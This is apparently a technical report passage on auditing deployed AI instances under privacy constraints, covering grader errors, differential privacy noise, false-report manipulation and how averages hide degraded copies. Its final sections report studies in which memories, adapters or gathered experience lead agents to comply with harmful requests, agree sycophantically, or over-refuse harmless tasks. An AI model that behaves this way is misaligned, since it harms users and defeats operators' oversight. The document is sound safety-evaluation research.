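With *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05, a recorded rate of 30% means a true rate of about 29%, so the grader is good enough for common abilities. If only one instance in a thousand has the ability, the recorded rate is 5.1%, and nearly all the passes are false. The correction is then very sensitive to *f*. If the laboratory had measured *f* as 0.04, the corrected estimate would be 1.3%, about thirteen times the true rate. The noise-only recordings show that a laboratory could easily be off by a percentage point. For rare abilities, the assessor is better off using exercises that a program can check.

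### News ranking and live experiments

Apple also used the system to tune a personalized ranking of news headlines in its Stocks app. One setting was the half-life of an article's score, which controls how quickly old news drops down the list. Phones tried random combinations of settings on their owners' reading history and sent back each combination with its loss, a measure of how poorly it predicted what the owner had read. Apple narrowed the search after each round.

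Labels were easier to get for news ranking than for speech. In one run, a tap on a headline counted as interest, and the final settings cut the prediction loss by 86%. Another run required the reader to stay in the article for a minimum number of seconds, and the loss fell by 23%. Apple then tried both sets of settings on live users, and daily article views rose by 1.98% with the first set and 1.87% with the second.

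The first run's offline numbers looked much better, but the two runs defined interest differently, so their losses aren't comparable. In live use, both raised article views by about the same amount. Only the second run, whose label was closer to reading than to tapping, increased the time people spent in the app, by 0.90%.

Apple's later test of an app-selection model shows a different kind of mismatch. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* reports that, in the evaluation, the old and new models would both have to ask which app the user meant 1.99% of the time. In a two-week live experiment on about 15 million devices, the new model asked 15.6% less often.

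A safety team can't run a similar experiment, because it would have to give half its users a more dangerous assistant and compare the number of break-ins. It could plant known procedures in consenting testers' instances and have experts mark the results. That would test the grader, but it wouldn't show how much real harm rises with the score.

### Which phones report

A phone took part in Apple's tests only if its owner had opted in to data collection and, as in Google's keyboard test, only while it was idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Paulik and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may bias the results. The way tasks end probably adds to the bias, because the server closes a task after a set time or once it has enough results, and ignores any that arrive later. Phones that charge every night on home wifi will mostly have reported by then, but phones that are rarely idle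 and plugged in may not have. A later section gives Google's figures on how many devices its systems reach.

If a fraction *r* of instances report, with an average score of μ_R, and the others would have averaged μ_N, the reported average is off by

$$(1-r)(\mu_R-\mu_N).$$

Suppose 10% report results and 2% of those pass, while 5% of the others would have passed. The measured pass rate would be 2%, but the true rate would be 4.7%. Testing a million instances instead of ten thousand would not reduce this error if the same kinds of people stayed out.

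For speech recognition, people who share analytics and people who don't may be fairly similar, since both make everyday requests such as calling a relative. A dangerous ability is more likely to be associated with having analytics turned off. The engineer may have turned them off because of her confidentiality agreements, and someone who uses an assistant to break into companies has a stronger reason to do so.

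Before training its app-selection model, Apple ran a private count of the devices with at least one usable record. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* has the words "ABSOLUTE NUMBER" in place of that count, though an assessor would at least want to know how many devices were eligible.

### Individual results on the server

Apple's 2021 system stored one evaluation result per device and left the team behind each feature to total them. Each phone sent its metrics over an encrypted channel, the server removed IP addresses and other identifiers, and a central database kept the results until Apple purged the old ones. Storing results separately let teams analyze them however they liked, as in the news search, and phones could report whenever they finished. Google's federated learning system, by contrast, brings groups of phones online together, which helps with secure aggregation.

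Apple protected model training more heavily than evaluation. Phones encrypted their model updates and added noise to them, and the server added more noise to the combined model. Paulik and colleagues describe no such noise for evaluation metrics. They considered the privacy risk less pressing there because a few numbers reveal less than a whole model update.

This reasoning works for an error rate, but a single passing result on an intrusion exercise can reveal which client the engineer's notes cover. Removing the IP address helps less if a report also includes details that narrow down the sender, such as a rare device type. However, Apple could use separate results to look for a small group of phones on which personalization did badly, which it could not do with a single total.

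### Apple's private measurement since 2021

Apple described newer methods in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025). For Genmoji, its custom emoji generator, Apple polls phones on whether a particular prompt fragment has appeared on them. The phones randomize their answers, much as in the coin-flip method, and Apple sets the odds so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. The post gives no value for epsilon.

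This method can reveal that people like dinosaurs in cowboy hats, but it would be useless for finding the engineer's firewall procedure because it guarantees that rare content stays hidden.

Emails are too long for such polling, so Apple writes synthetic ones, such as an invitation to play tennis, and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its topic and style. Phones compare these embeddings with a few of their owners' recent emails and report the closest match, again protected by differential privacy. Apple uses the most frequently reported matches to generate realistic training and test data, and can then test models in its own laboratory rather than on the phones. An assessor could use the same method to make invented users' memories more typical, but it would still leave out unusual ones.

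Both methods rely on people who share device analytics, which Apple still makes a condition in its *Apple Intelligence & Privacy* policy of September 14, 2026. On the same day, iOS 27 began asking users who turn on Siri AI to share their audio and text (Miller, 2026, *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*). In *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*, Tsai (2026) quotes Miller's explanation that Apple collects the same kinds of data as before but now also trains its foundation models on that data. Apple had said when it introduced its third generation of foundation models that it did not train them on user interactions.

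Apple also still pays people to check answers. Under *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 26, 2026, Apple may store opted-in users' interactions for up to two years, and graders review some of them. A grader may see the names of a user's contacts or installed apps when these are relevant. For example, a grader can't easily tell whether "call Siobhan" reached the right person without knowing which Siobhans the user knows.

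A federated capability test could use volunteers in the same way. Experts would mark the answers of a few thousand users who agreed to human review, and the operator would use the marks to measure the on-device grader's *s* and *f*. Other users' answers would stay on their machines. The measured error rates would apply to all users only if the grader did as well on other users' answers as on the volunteers'.

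## Federated classifier metrics and the cost of privacy noise

A grader that sorts answers into passes and failures is a classifier, and its error rates *s* and *f* are standard classifier metrics. Measuring them requires hand-marked answers, and the marks can be as private as the answers. For instance, a bank whose staff mark its assistant's work may not want to share a list of the assistant's mistakes. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (Cormode and Markov, 2022) shows how to compute such metrics while every mark stays with its owner, and how much less accurate they become under each kind of privacy protection. Cormode and Markov were at Meta and had more ordinary uses in mind, such as checking a deployed model's predictions against what users click on.

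### Metrics from sums

Suppose 100,000 instances take a test, and 100 of them exceed the capability threshold that worries an assessor. With *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05, the grader correctly flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 4,995 of the other 99,900. Its *recall*, the share of real cases it finds, is the same quantity as *s*, 0.90. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 90/5,085, or less than 2%. Its *accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 95%.

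If only 0.1% of cases should be flagged, a grader that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Xu and Cormode (2025), in *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves*, give this as a reason not to rely on accuracy when one class is rare. However, accuracy and loss are the metrics that federated learning software typically supports.

All three metrics come from four counts: correct flags, incorrect flags, missed cases and correct dismissals. Each device knows which of the four applies to it, so it can send a 1 and three 0s. Secure aggregation adds up the reports, and the server divides the totals to get the exact metrics.

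Many graders produce a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict, and an assessor may want to choose the cutoff later. Lowering the cutoff raises recall but also produces more false flags, and the ROC curve plots recall against the rate of false flags at each cutoff. The area under this curve, the ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Computing the ROC-AUC directly would mean comparing scores on different people's devices.

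Cormode and Markov avoid this by dividing the scores into *B* ranges, or buckets. Each device reports its bucket and whether its case is real. If bucket *i* contains *p*ᵢ real cases and *n*ᵢ others, out of *P* and *N* in total, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}=\frac{1}{PN}\sum_i\Big(p_i\sum_{j<i}n_j+\tfrac12\,p_i n_i\Big).$$

In an example with ten real cases and ten others, the low, middle and high buckets hold one, three and six of the real cases, and six, three and one of the others. The real case is in the higher bucket in 72 of the 100 possible pairs. Another 21 pairs share a bucket, so it is unclear which score is higher, and the formula counts half of them. The estimate is 0.825, and the true value must be between 0.72 and 0.93.

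More buckets narrow that range. If *B* buckets each contain the same number of cases, the error is at most 1/(2*B*), so 50 buckets keep it at or below 0.01. To place the boundaries, the server first collects counts for halves of the score range, then quarters, eighths and so on. When scores are spread fairly smoothly, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*B*², and in Cormode and Markov's tests 100 buckets gave errors of about 0.00001.

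Exact totals still have the Monday-and-Tuesday problem. Cormode and Markov also cite earlier work showing that outsiders can recover some of the underlying data from a published ROC curve.

### Averaging each participant's metric

*FLAM* (Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging a metric such as precision across participants can give a result far from the metric for the pooled data. Common federated learning software uses this simpler method. Each participant computes its own score, and the server averages the scores, weighting each participant by its number of examples.

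Suppose two companies each label 100 answers. At the first, the grader flags 10 answers, 9 of them correctly, so its precision is 0.90. At the second, it flags 50, 10 of them correctly, so its precision is 0.20. Weighting the two precisions by the number of answers labeled gives an average of 0.55. But only 19 of the 60 flags were correct overall, so the pooled precision is 0.32. The average is wrong because precision is a share of flags, so the weights should be the number of flags, not answers.

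In Stricker and colleagues' experiments, with four participants and no privacy noise, averaging changed a version of precision by up to 0.39. This happened with image data that they had divided so unevenly that each participant had a class of image the others lacked. For forecasts of solar power output, the R² score, which measures how much of the variation a model explains, was off by up to 0.26. Accuracy was unaffected because its denominator is the number of examples, which is also the weight used in the averaging.

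Their remedy is to have participants send counts, which the server sums before computing the metric. This suits secure aggregation, which already produces sums. It also avoids the problem that most personal devices will have flagged nothing, which leaves their precision undefined. Scikit-learn, which Stricker and colleagues used, records undefined precision as 0 by default, and thousands of those zeros would pull an average across devices close to zero.

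An average over companies can still be useful if the assessor wants to know how well the grader works at a typical company. The report just has to say which of the two numbers it gives.

### Central noise on one count

To isolate the effect of privacy noise, suppose the grader makes no errors and each of the 100,000 instances correctly reports a single yes or no for whether it exceeds the threshold. The true total of yes reports is 100.

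For central differential privacy, the usual choice is Laplace noise, whose density *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) gives as

$$\mathrm{Lap}(x\mid b)=\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|x|/b}.$$

The curve peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, and *b* sets its width. Adding or removing one instance changes the count by at most 1, a maximum known as the count's *sensitivity*. Sliding the curve sideways by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most *e*^(1/*b*). Differential privacy permits a factor of *e*^ε, so *b* = 1/ε is wide enough. The variance of Laplace noise is 2*b*², and its standard deviation is therefore

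$$\sqrt{2}\,b=\frac{\sqrt2}{\varepsilon}\approx 1.4\quad\text{at }\varepsilon=1.$$

The published count will be within 3 of the true count of 100 about 95% of the time, so for a group of this size the privacy noise barely affects accuracy.

At ε = 1, a published count cannot reliably show whether there was one dangerous instance or none. It can shift the odds between the two by a factor of at most *e*, or about 2.7, so an assessor who started at even odds could never become more than 73% sure, whatever analysis they used. This limit is the privacy protection guaranteed to the instance's owner. Ten instances are easy to tell from none, since noise greater than 5 occurs only about once in 300 releases.

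These figures apply when each person contributes one instance. If the guarantee has to cover a whole tenant, whose instances could change the count by thousands, the noise must grow to match. The same problem arises when testing inside tenant environments.

Cormode and Markov's *distributed noise* gives nearly the same accuracy without a trusted party. Each device adds a small random share before masking its report, and the shares sum to a whole-number version of Laplace noise. With 100,000 devices, only about one on average adds anything other than zero, so an individual report has almost no protection of its own and depends on secure aggregation to hide it. If a tenth of the devices drop out, a tenth of the noise variance is lost too, so the operator has to make each share slightly larger in advance.

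### Randomized response on every device

The coin-flip method for local differential privacy is a form of *randomized response*, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for survey questions that people might not answer honestly. To match any chosen ε, the device tells the truth with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and gives the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, *p* is 0.731. A true yes is then *e* times as likely as a true no to produce the report "yes", which is as much as the definition allows.

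The 100 dangerous instances send about 73 yeses, and the other 99,900 send about 26,867 false yeses, for a total of 26,940. If no instances were dangerous, the expected total would be 26,894. The assessor is therefore looking for a difference of 46 in a total with a standard deviation of about 140 (the square root of 100,000 × 0.731 × 0.269).

To estimate the true count from the number of yeses *Y* among *n* devices, the server subtracts the false yeses it would expect if every true answer were no, and scales up what is left:

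$$\hat k=\frac{Y-n(1-p)}{2p-1}.$$

At ε = 1 the divisor is 0.462, so the random variation also grows, from 140 to 303. In general the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{n}\;\frac{e^{\varepsilon/2}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

An estimate with a standard deviation of 303 is useless when the true count is 100, because it would fall below zero in 37% of surveys. The operator would need about 8.3 million instances for the count at the same rate, one in a thousand, to reach three standard deviations.

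It could also raise epsilon. At ε = 5 the standard deviation falls to 26, so the count of 100 would stand out from the noise. But each device would then report its true answer 99.3% of the time, and about 13% of the devices that reported yes would be dangerous, compared with 0.27% at ε = 1 and 0.1% of all devices. A list of suspects that is 13% correct could be very useful to an operator, and the engineer might reasonably object to being on it.

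### Errors in Cormode and Markov's tests

Cormode and Markov derive how fast the errors shrink as the number of examples *M* grows. Their results, without constant factors, are:

| Metric | Secure aggregation | Distributed noise | Local noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, recall, accuracy at a fixed cutoff | exact | 1/(εM) | 1/(ε√M) |
| The same, with the cutoff chosen later | 1/B | 1/(εM)^(2/3) | 1/(ε^(2/3) M^(1/3)) |
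| ROC-AUC | 1/B² | (1/ε + 1/B)/M | h/(ε√M) |

Here *h* is the number of times the server halves the score range. At a fixed cutoff, using a hundred times as many devices cuts the error a hundredfold with distributed noise but only tenfold with local noise. Leaving the cutoff open increases the error because each bucket adds its own noise. Using fewer buckets reduces the noise, but then the assessor can't place the cutoff precisely. With 100,000 examples and ε = 1, the formulas balance noise against precision at roughly 2,150 buckets for distributed noise and 46 for local noise.

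They simulated the methods on three datasets from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Each dataset had 600,000 to a million rows, and each simulated client held one example. With the best number of buckets, the errors in precision, recall and accuracy were around 0.001 under distributed noise and 0.005 under local noise. They considered an error of 0.005 small enough for detecting drift in a deployed classifier, but large enough to complicate a comparison between two classifiers. Accurate estimates required more than 10,000 clients with distributed noise and more than 100,000 with local noise.

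Cormode and Markov used ε = 1 for distributed noise and ε = 5 for local noise, so the two error figures look closer than they would at equal ε. The formula for randomized response gives about 12 times as much noise at ε = 1 as at ε = 5.

They also studied calibration, which adjusts scores so that, for example, answers with a score of 0.6 are correct 60% of the time. An estimated error rate like Apple's depends on calibrated scores. Calibrated scores were off by about 0.01 on average, and distributed noise hardly changed that, because each bucket contained so few examples that chance affected the result more than the privacy noise did. Local noise raised the error to 0.02 or more.

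For dangerous capabilities, the main weakness in these results is the assumption that both classes are common. Cormode and Markov's three datasets were roughly balanced. Their proof for recall gives an error of order √*M*/(ε*P*) under local noise, where *M* is the total number of examples and *P* is the number of real cases. With 100 real cases among 100,000 examples and ε = 1, that error is about 3, but recall can't exceed 1. Central or distributed noise still works when real cases are this rare. For example, if the server adds noise separately to the counts of 90 correct flags and 10 missed cases, the recall estimate is 0.90 with a standard deviation of about 0.013.

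In a later paper, Xu and Cormode drop local noise as too inaccurate and estimate whole curves under distributed noise. With around 100 points per curve and ε up to 1, the area between the true and estimated curves was often close to 0.001 for ROC curves and was below 0.01 for precision-recall curves. Each device sends about 32 kilobytes per histogram. Rare positives are a problem here too, because the error bound for the precision-recall curve grows in proportion to the ratio of negatives to positives. When one case in a thousand is positive, the bound is close to 1 even with 1,024 points, so it guarantees almost nothing. The measured errors were sometimes smaller, but only because the classifiers did so badly on rare cases that precision was near zero everywhere, which made the curve flat and easy to estimate.

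### Forty releases from one budget

An assessor will want more than one count. Suppose the operator runs ten capability tests every quarter and has promised each user a total ε of 1 for the year. Under the simplest accounting, each of the forty counts gets ε = 1/40. The scale *b* becomes 40, and the standard deviation rises to 40 × √2, or about 57.

The count of 100 is now less than two standard deviations from zero. Even if no instance exceeded any of the thresholds all year, one or two of the forty published counts would probably be above 100 by chance. The operator can get smaller errors by asking less:

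| Questions asked during the year | Releases | Central noise (standard deviation) | Local noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, once | 1 | 1.4 | 303 |
| "Over the threshold on any of the ten tests?", every quarter | 4 | 5.7 | 607 |
| Ten tests, once | 10 | 14 | 959 |
| Ten tests, every quarter | 40 | 57 | 1,919 |

The local figures assume that each device answers only one of the questions, at the full ε of 1, and that the server scales up the result. Cormode and Markov similarly divide devices among the levels of their histogram. If every device instead answered all forty questions at ε = 1/40, the standard deviation would be about 12,650. Dividing devices into groups would not help with central noise, because each group would contain only two or three of the 100 dangerous instances, and scaling up from so few would add a sampling error of about 62 to the 57 from noise.

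The budget can be divided unequally. Giving half of it to the intrusion test would reduce that test's noise to about 11 per quarter and raise the noise on the other nine to about 102. Cormode and Markov leave the best division as an open problem. More careful accounting also reduces the noise. With Gaussian noise and a delta of one in a million, a standard formula gives about 34 per count instead of 57.

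A histogram of one test's scores uses no more of the privacy budget than a single count. Each instance is in only one bucket, so adding or removing it changes only one count, and each count can use the full epsilon. However, an assessor who adds up several buckets also adds up their noise, and the noise in a sum of sixteen buckets has four times the standard deviation of the noise in one.

Someone has to track how much of the privacy budget the operator has already used. Daly and colleagues describe one of Google's enclave systems, which lets outsiders verify its budgets.

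### Sampling, differing data and noise together

Evaluations are often used to choose between alternatives, such as two versions of a memory feature. In *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022) measured how often noise leads to a bad choice. They trained small image and text models with many settings, used a noisy federated evaluation to pick the best of 16, and then checked the winner's true performance on all the test clients. They varied one source of noise at a time.

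Evaluating on very few clients raised the winner's median error rate by up to 8% on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, and by up to 2% on the three other datasets. Evaluating on about 100 clients nearly matched a full evaluation.

Small samples of clients led to worse choices when the clients had different kinds of data. When Kuo and colleagues reshuffled the test data to make clients more alike, the same sample sizes led to better choices. The differences had no effect when they evaluated on every client.

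*Biased participation.* Another experiment made clients more likely to take part if the model already worked well for them. On CIFAR10 with small samples, the winning setting's error rate reached 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Some settings worked perfectly for a few clients and badly for nearly everyone else, and the biased sample favored them.

Kuo and colleagues added Laplace noise to each average accuracy, with a scale equal to the number of evaluations divided by the product of ε and the number of clients. At ε = 1, comparing 16 settings on 100 clients adds noise with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points to each accuracy. With 10,000 clients, the standard deviation is 0.23 points. When they evaluated on fewer than 1% of clients at ε = 1, the setting they chose was about as good as one picked at random.

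With 1% sampling and ε = 100 (very weak privacy), the tuning method that had been best without noise became the worst on every dataset. The noise most affected Hyperband and BOHB, which save time by dropping weak candidates after many quick evaluations. An assessor who shortens a capability test by dropping exercises after a quick first round could have the same problem.

Kuo and colleagues found that tuning on public data from a similar task, without any private evaluation, often worked better than tuning on noisy results from the real clients. An operator choosing between two memory features might likewise do better by testing them on invented users in the laboratory. But laboratory tests would not help count the 100 dangerous instances, which exist only in the field. Sampling 100 clients would not be enough either, because even a random sample of 1,000 of the 100,000 instances has a 37%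 chance of including none of the dangerous ones. Kuo and colleagues studied average performance and left the worst-served clients to future work.

### False reports

So far every device has followed the protocol. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 devices always answer no, whether because of a bug, a privacy tool or their owners' wishes, and that none of them exceeds the threshold. An honest device below the threshold would sometimes say yes, and the server's formula subtracts 0.269 per device to allow for this. It subtracts the same amount for a device that never says yes, then divides by 0.462. Each such device therefore lowers the estimate by

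$$\frac{1-p}{2p-1}=\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\approx 0.58,$$

and 1,000 of them lower it by about 582 on average. The expected estimate falls from 100 to −482. With central noise, the same 1,000 devices would have no effect, since their true answers were no anyway. Even if some did exceed the threshold, they could hide only themselves.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that this weakness extends beyond randomized response to every local protocol in which each device sends a single message. If *m* of *n* devices send false reports, they can shift an estimated proportion by an amount of order *m*/(ε*n*). Under any protocol, private or not, false data from *m* devices shifts it by *m*/*n*. The two bounds are similar in size at ε = 1, and central noise would not stop 1,000 false yeses from adding 1,000 to the count. The gap widens as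 ε shrinks. At ε = 1/40, each device that always reports no lowers the estimated count by about 39.5, so 1,000 of them lower it by about 39,500. Local noise makes each message nearly independent of the device's data, so the server has to magnify small differences, including false ones.

The damage also grows with the number of possible answers, *d*. Cheu and colleagues' bound for estimating how common each answer is is larger by a factor of about √*d*. If devices reported exactly which of the twenty intrusion exercises they had solved, there would be about a million possible answers. False reports from one device in a thousand could then make the result meaningless at ε = 1, if we ignore constants and logarithms. A histogram with four buckets is much less vulnerable to false reports.

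Cheu and colleagues recommend either ensuring that devices randomize correctly, for instance through software attestation, or using cryptography to imitate central noise. Designers can combine the second approach with checks on what devices send. *Distributed HDMM* (2025), a method for answering many statistical queries under distributed noise, is compatible with cryptographic proofs that each input is within a reasonable range, but it cannot guarantee a correct total if the server is dishonest. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies protocols in which two or more servers jointly detect invalid reports and remove them before adding up the rest. The specification was still an Internet-Draft in June 2026.

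These checks would catch one device claiming to be 5,000 instances, so they limit each device to a single vote. They can't catch a false "no", because "no" is a valid answer. *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) had each client prove that its model's loss was below a threshold without revealing the loss. For a small image classifier, evaluating the model and producing the proof took less than half a second. But the proof covered only the comparison with the threshold, not the calculation that produced the loss, so a client could enter a false loss and still produce a valid proof.

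## Failures that population averages conceal

Even if every device reports honestly and the server adds no noise, an average score can look good while a small share of the model's copies have become much less safe. Oh and Bui (2026) argue in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* that federated systems are especially prone to this, because the rules that keep users' data private also stop the operator from seeing how individual copies behave.

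In this setting, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, adapt a large general-purpose model without sharing their data. Each client freezes the model's weights and trains a small adapter. The server averages the adapters and sends the average back, and every client starts its next round of training from there. The network engineer's assistant differs in that nobody averages her notes with anyone else's.

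### Six silent failures

Oh and Bui list six failures that can go unnoticed in such a system. *Amplified bias* means adaptation has widened the performance gap between demographic groups. *Confidence miscalibration* means the model starts assigning high confidence to wrong answers. *Fairness collapse* is a growing spread in quality across clients, measured as a standard deviation. *Out-of-domain degradation* means a model tuned to one client's data does badly on other clients' data. *Adaptation misalignment* and *alignment erosion* matter most for safety.

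Adaptation misalignment can happen within a single round of training. Client *k* chooses the adapter Δₖ that minimizes *E*ₖ, the error on its own data, and in doing so greatly raises *B*, a separate measure of how far the model falls short of safe behavior:

$$F_k=F_0+\Delta_k,\qquad \Delta_k=\arg\min_{\Delta}E_k(F_0+\Delta),\qquad B(F_k)\gg B(F_0).$$

Here *F*₀ is the released model and *F*ₖ is the client's version. A law firm, for example, might train an adapter on thousands of contracts. None of them contains a refusal, so the model may become less likely to refuse as it learns the firm's style. The server receives the adapter, but it is hard to determine from it whether the model has also forgotten something. The adapter's small size doesn't prevent such forgetting. Oh and Bui cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples compromised a model's safety training.

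Alignment erosion is more gradual. Let *S*(*F*, *c*) be a score from 0 to 1 for how well model *F* follows rule *c*, such as refusing to write malware. Erosion occurs when *S*(*F*ₖ, *c*) falls below *S*(*F*₀, *c*), even if the model does its ordinary tasks just as well. Because each round starts from the previous round's average, small losses can add up. A refusal rate of 95% that fell by half a percentage point per round would drop to 70% in fifty rounds.

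### Visibility to the server

An operator that runs a model centrally can compare its outputs with correct answers. In federated learning the outputs stay with the clients, and secure aggregation hides each client's update, where the first sign of trouble would often appear. A failure that affects only a few clients may not show up in the global figures either. Oh and Bui conclude that the privacy design itself makes these failures hard to detect, and that training a model privately is not enough to make it trustworthy.

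Oh and Bui's argument is strongest for systems in which devices send only training updates. Even there, the server has the averaged adapter, so it could run a refusal test on the combined model after every round and catch the fifty-round decline. It could not test the local copies that people use. But computing *S* takes only a fixed set of requests and a grader, so each device could score its own copy and send the result through secure aggregation. Oh and Bui call for auditing methods that work from aggregates, but they don't design one.

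They also rated whether twelve benchmarks measure each failure directly, partly or not at all. None of the six federated benchmarks (LEAF, FedScale, FLamby, FedLLM-Bench, FLHetBench and PFLlib) directly measures alignment erosion, and only FedLLM-Bench does so in part. Four of the six centralized benchmarks (DecodingTrust, JailbreakBench, TrustLLM and HarmBench) measure it directly, but they assume that the tester has access to the model. Only one of the twelve, FedLLM-Bench, directly measures adaptation misalignment.

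Oh and Bui acknowledge that their ratings involve subjective judgment. Their paper presents a taxonomy but no experiment, so an assessor can't learn from it how often any of the six failures happens.

### Evidence that adapted state changes capability

Other researchers have tested individual models with and without adapted state. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, reports a 39% performance gain on the company's internal search tasks from combining a memory tool with context editing, which clears old tool results out of the text the model is working from. Context editing alone gave 29%, so memory, which sometimes gets credit for the whole 39%, added about 8% on top of that (1.39/1.29).

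Memories can also supply knowledge that a model lacks. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated chats in which a user expressed a view on a scientific, medical or moral question. They then asked models the same question, giving them only the notes that a commercial memory system had saved from the chat. When the user had been right, the notes corrected 38–43% of the models' wrong answers on science and medicine. Such notes can be very short. On the moral questions, one system, Mem0, saved an average of 1.3 notes per chat, or about 47 tokens. Similarly, the engineer's one firewall procedure could plausibly determine whether her assistant passes an exercise.

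When the user had been wrong in the chat, the memory notes misled the models. On moral questions that GPT-5.2 answered correctly without context, it switched to the user's wrong answer 5.7% of the time after reading the whole chat and 41.2% of the time after reading Mem0's notes. On science and medicine questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%. Bensal and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to how memory systems condense a chat, which can keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction.

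### Evidence on refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B went through a benchmark of ordinary software problems for three rounds and recorded strategies that worked. With those strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The attack success rate rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because more than half of the requests it no longer refused still failed.

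In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models experience from harmless tasks, and all seven then carried out more harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. On a web-browsing benchmark, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Longer prompts can weaken safety by themselves, so they also tried replacing the experience with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38%, close to its original 37%.

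They also read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe. In most, the experience had encouraged the agent to press on with the task. In others, it had fixed formatting errors that used to stop the agent from finishing. Such fixes accounted for 39% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's cases on a benchmark of simulated household tasks. In these cases the agent had become more able to do harm without becoming more willing, so a capability test would detect the change, but a count of refusals might not.

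Personal memories can make models refuse fewer harmful requests. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models memories from the everyday conversations of ten personas. GPT-4o complied with 14.5% of harmful requests without memories and with 24.5% to 29.3% with them, depending on the memory system. Compliance rose mainly when the memories matched the subject of the request, such as when a user with money troubles asked about financial crime.

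The effect also depended on the persona. When Guo and colleagues rephrased the requests in each user's own voice, compliance rose most for Deborah, who had lost relatives and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support. It rose only slightly for Evan, who mostly talked about his daily routine. An average over the ten personas would understate the increase for Deborah and overstate it for Evan.

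Adapted state can also make a model more cautious. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, added a short, bland bio of a project coordinator to 176 agent tasks. GPT 5.2's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from 48.9% to 52.8%, but its average score on harmless versions of the tasks fell from 62.3% to 55.7%. If the refusal rate rose five points on half of an operator's instances and fell five points on the other half, the average wouldn't change.

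### Evidence on agreement, documents and adapters

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite inappropriate agreement. Putting a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so a laboratory that used one standard profile for every message would have missed most of the effect.

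These profiles were synthetic, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* used two weeks of real chats from 38 students, who each sent about 90 queries. Memory profiles made from the chats were associated with a 45-point rise in agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro and no significant change for GPT 5.1.

Even harmless retrieved documents can make answers less safe. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 7.9% with safe ones. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares four conditions that could help explain such results: no documents, random documents, documents on the topic and documents containing the exact answer. A tester could run the same conditions on a tenant's own library.

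Results conflict on whether adapters trained on harmless data weaken safety. *SaLoRA* (2025) reports that they did in four chat models, but in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), one such adapter raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. The language of the data can also matter. According to *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), harmless training made Gemma-3-1B-IT much more compliant with harmful requests in every language tested except Irish, often doubling its compliance rate.

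A model's safety after fine-tuning also depends partly on chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the random seed, after otherwise identical training. An operator therefore can't assume that one tenant's adapter is safe because another tenant's, trained on similar data, passed a test.

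None of these experiments measured how many deployed instances have changed. But since the effects vary so much by model, user and even random seed, some instances in a large population are probably far from the average.

### When 1% of instances change

Suppose that 99% of an operator's instances still refuse 95% of harmful requests, but the other 1% have fallen to 35%. The average is then

$$0.99\times95\%+0.01\times35\%=94.4\%.$$

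If scores fall by 60 points for 1% of the population and stay the same for everyone else, the average falls by 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 points.

If 100,000 instances each received twenty harmful requests, the average would be accurate to within a few hundredths of a point. An assessor would notice the drop but couldn't tell its cause from the average alone, which would also be 94.4% if every instance had become slightly less careful or if the grader had changed a little. The assessor could tell these cases apart using other statistics from the same reports. The table assumes that an instance has the same chance of refusing each request.

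| Statistic | All instances refuse 95% | 1% refuse only 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Standard deviation across instances | 4.9 points | 7.8 points |
| 5th percentile of requests refused | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| 0.5th percentile of requests refused | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Instances that refused 13 or fewer | 3 | 1,002 |
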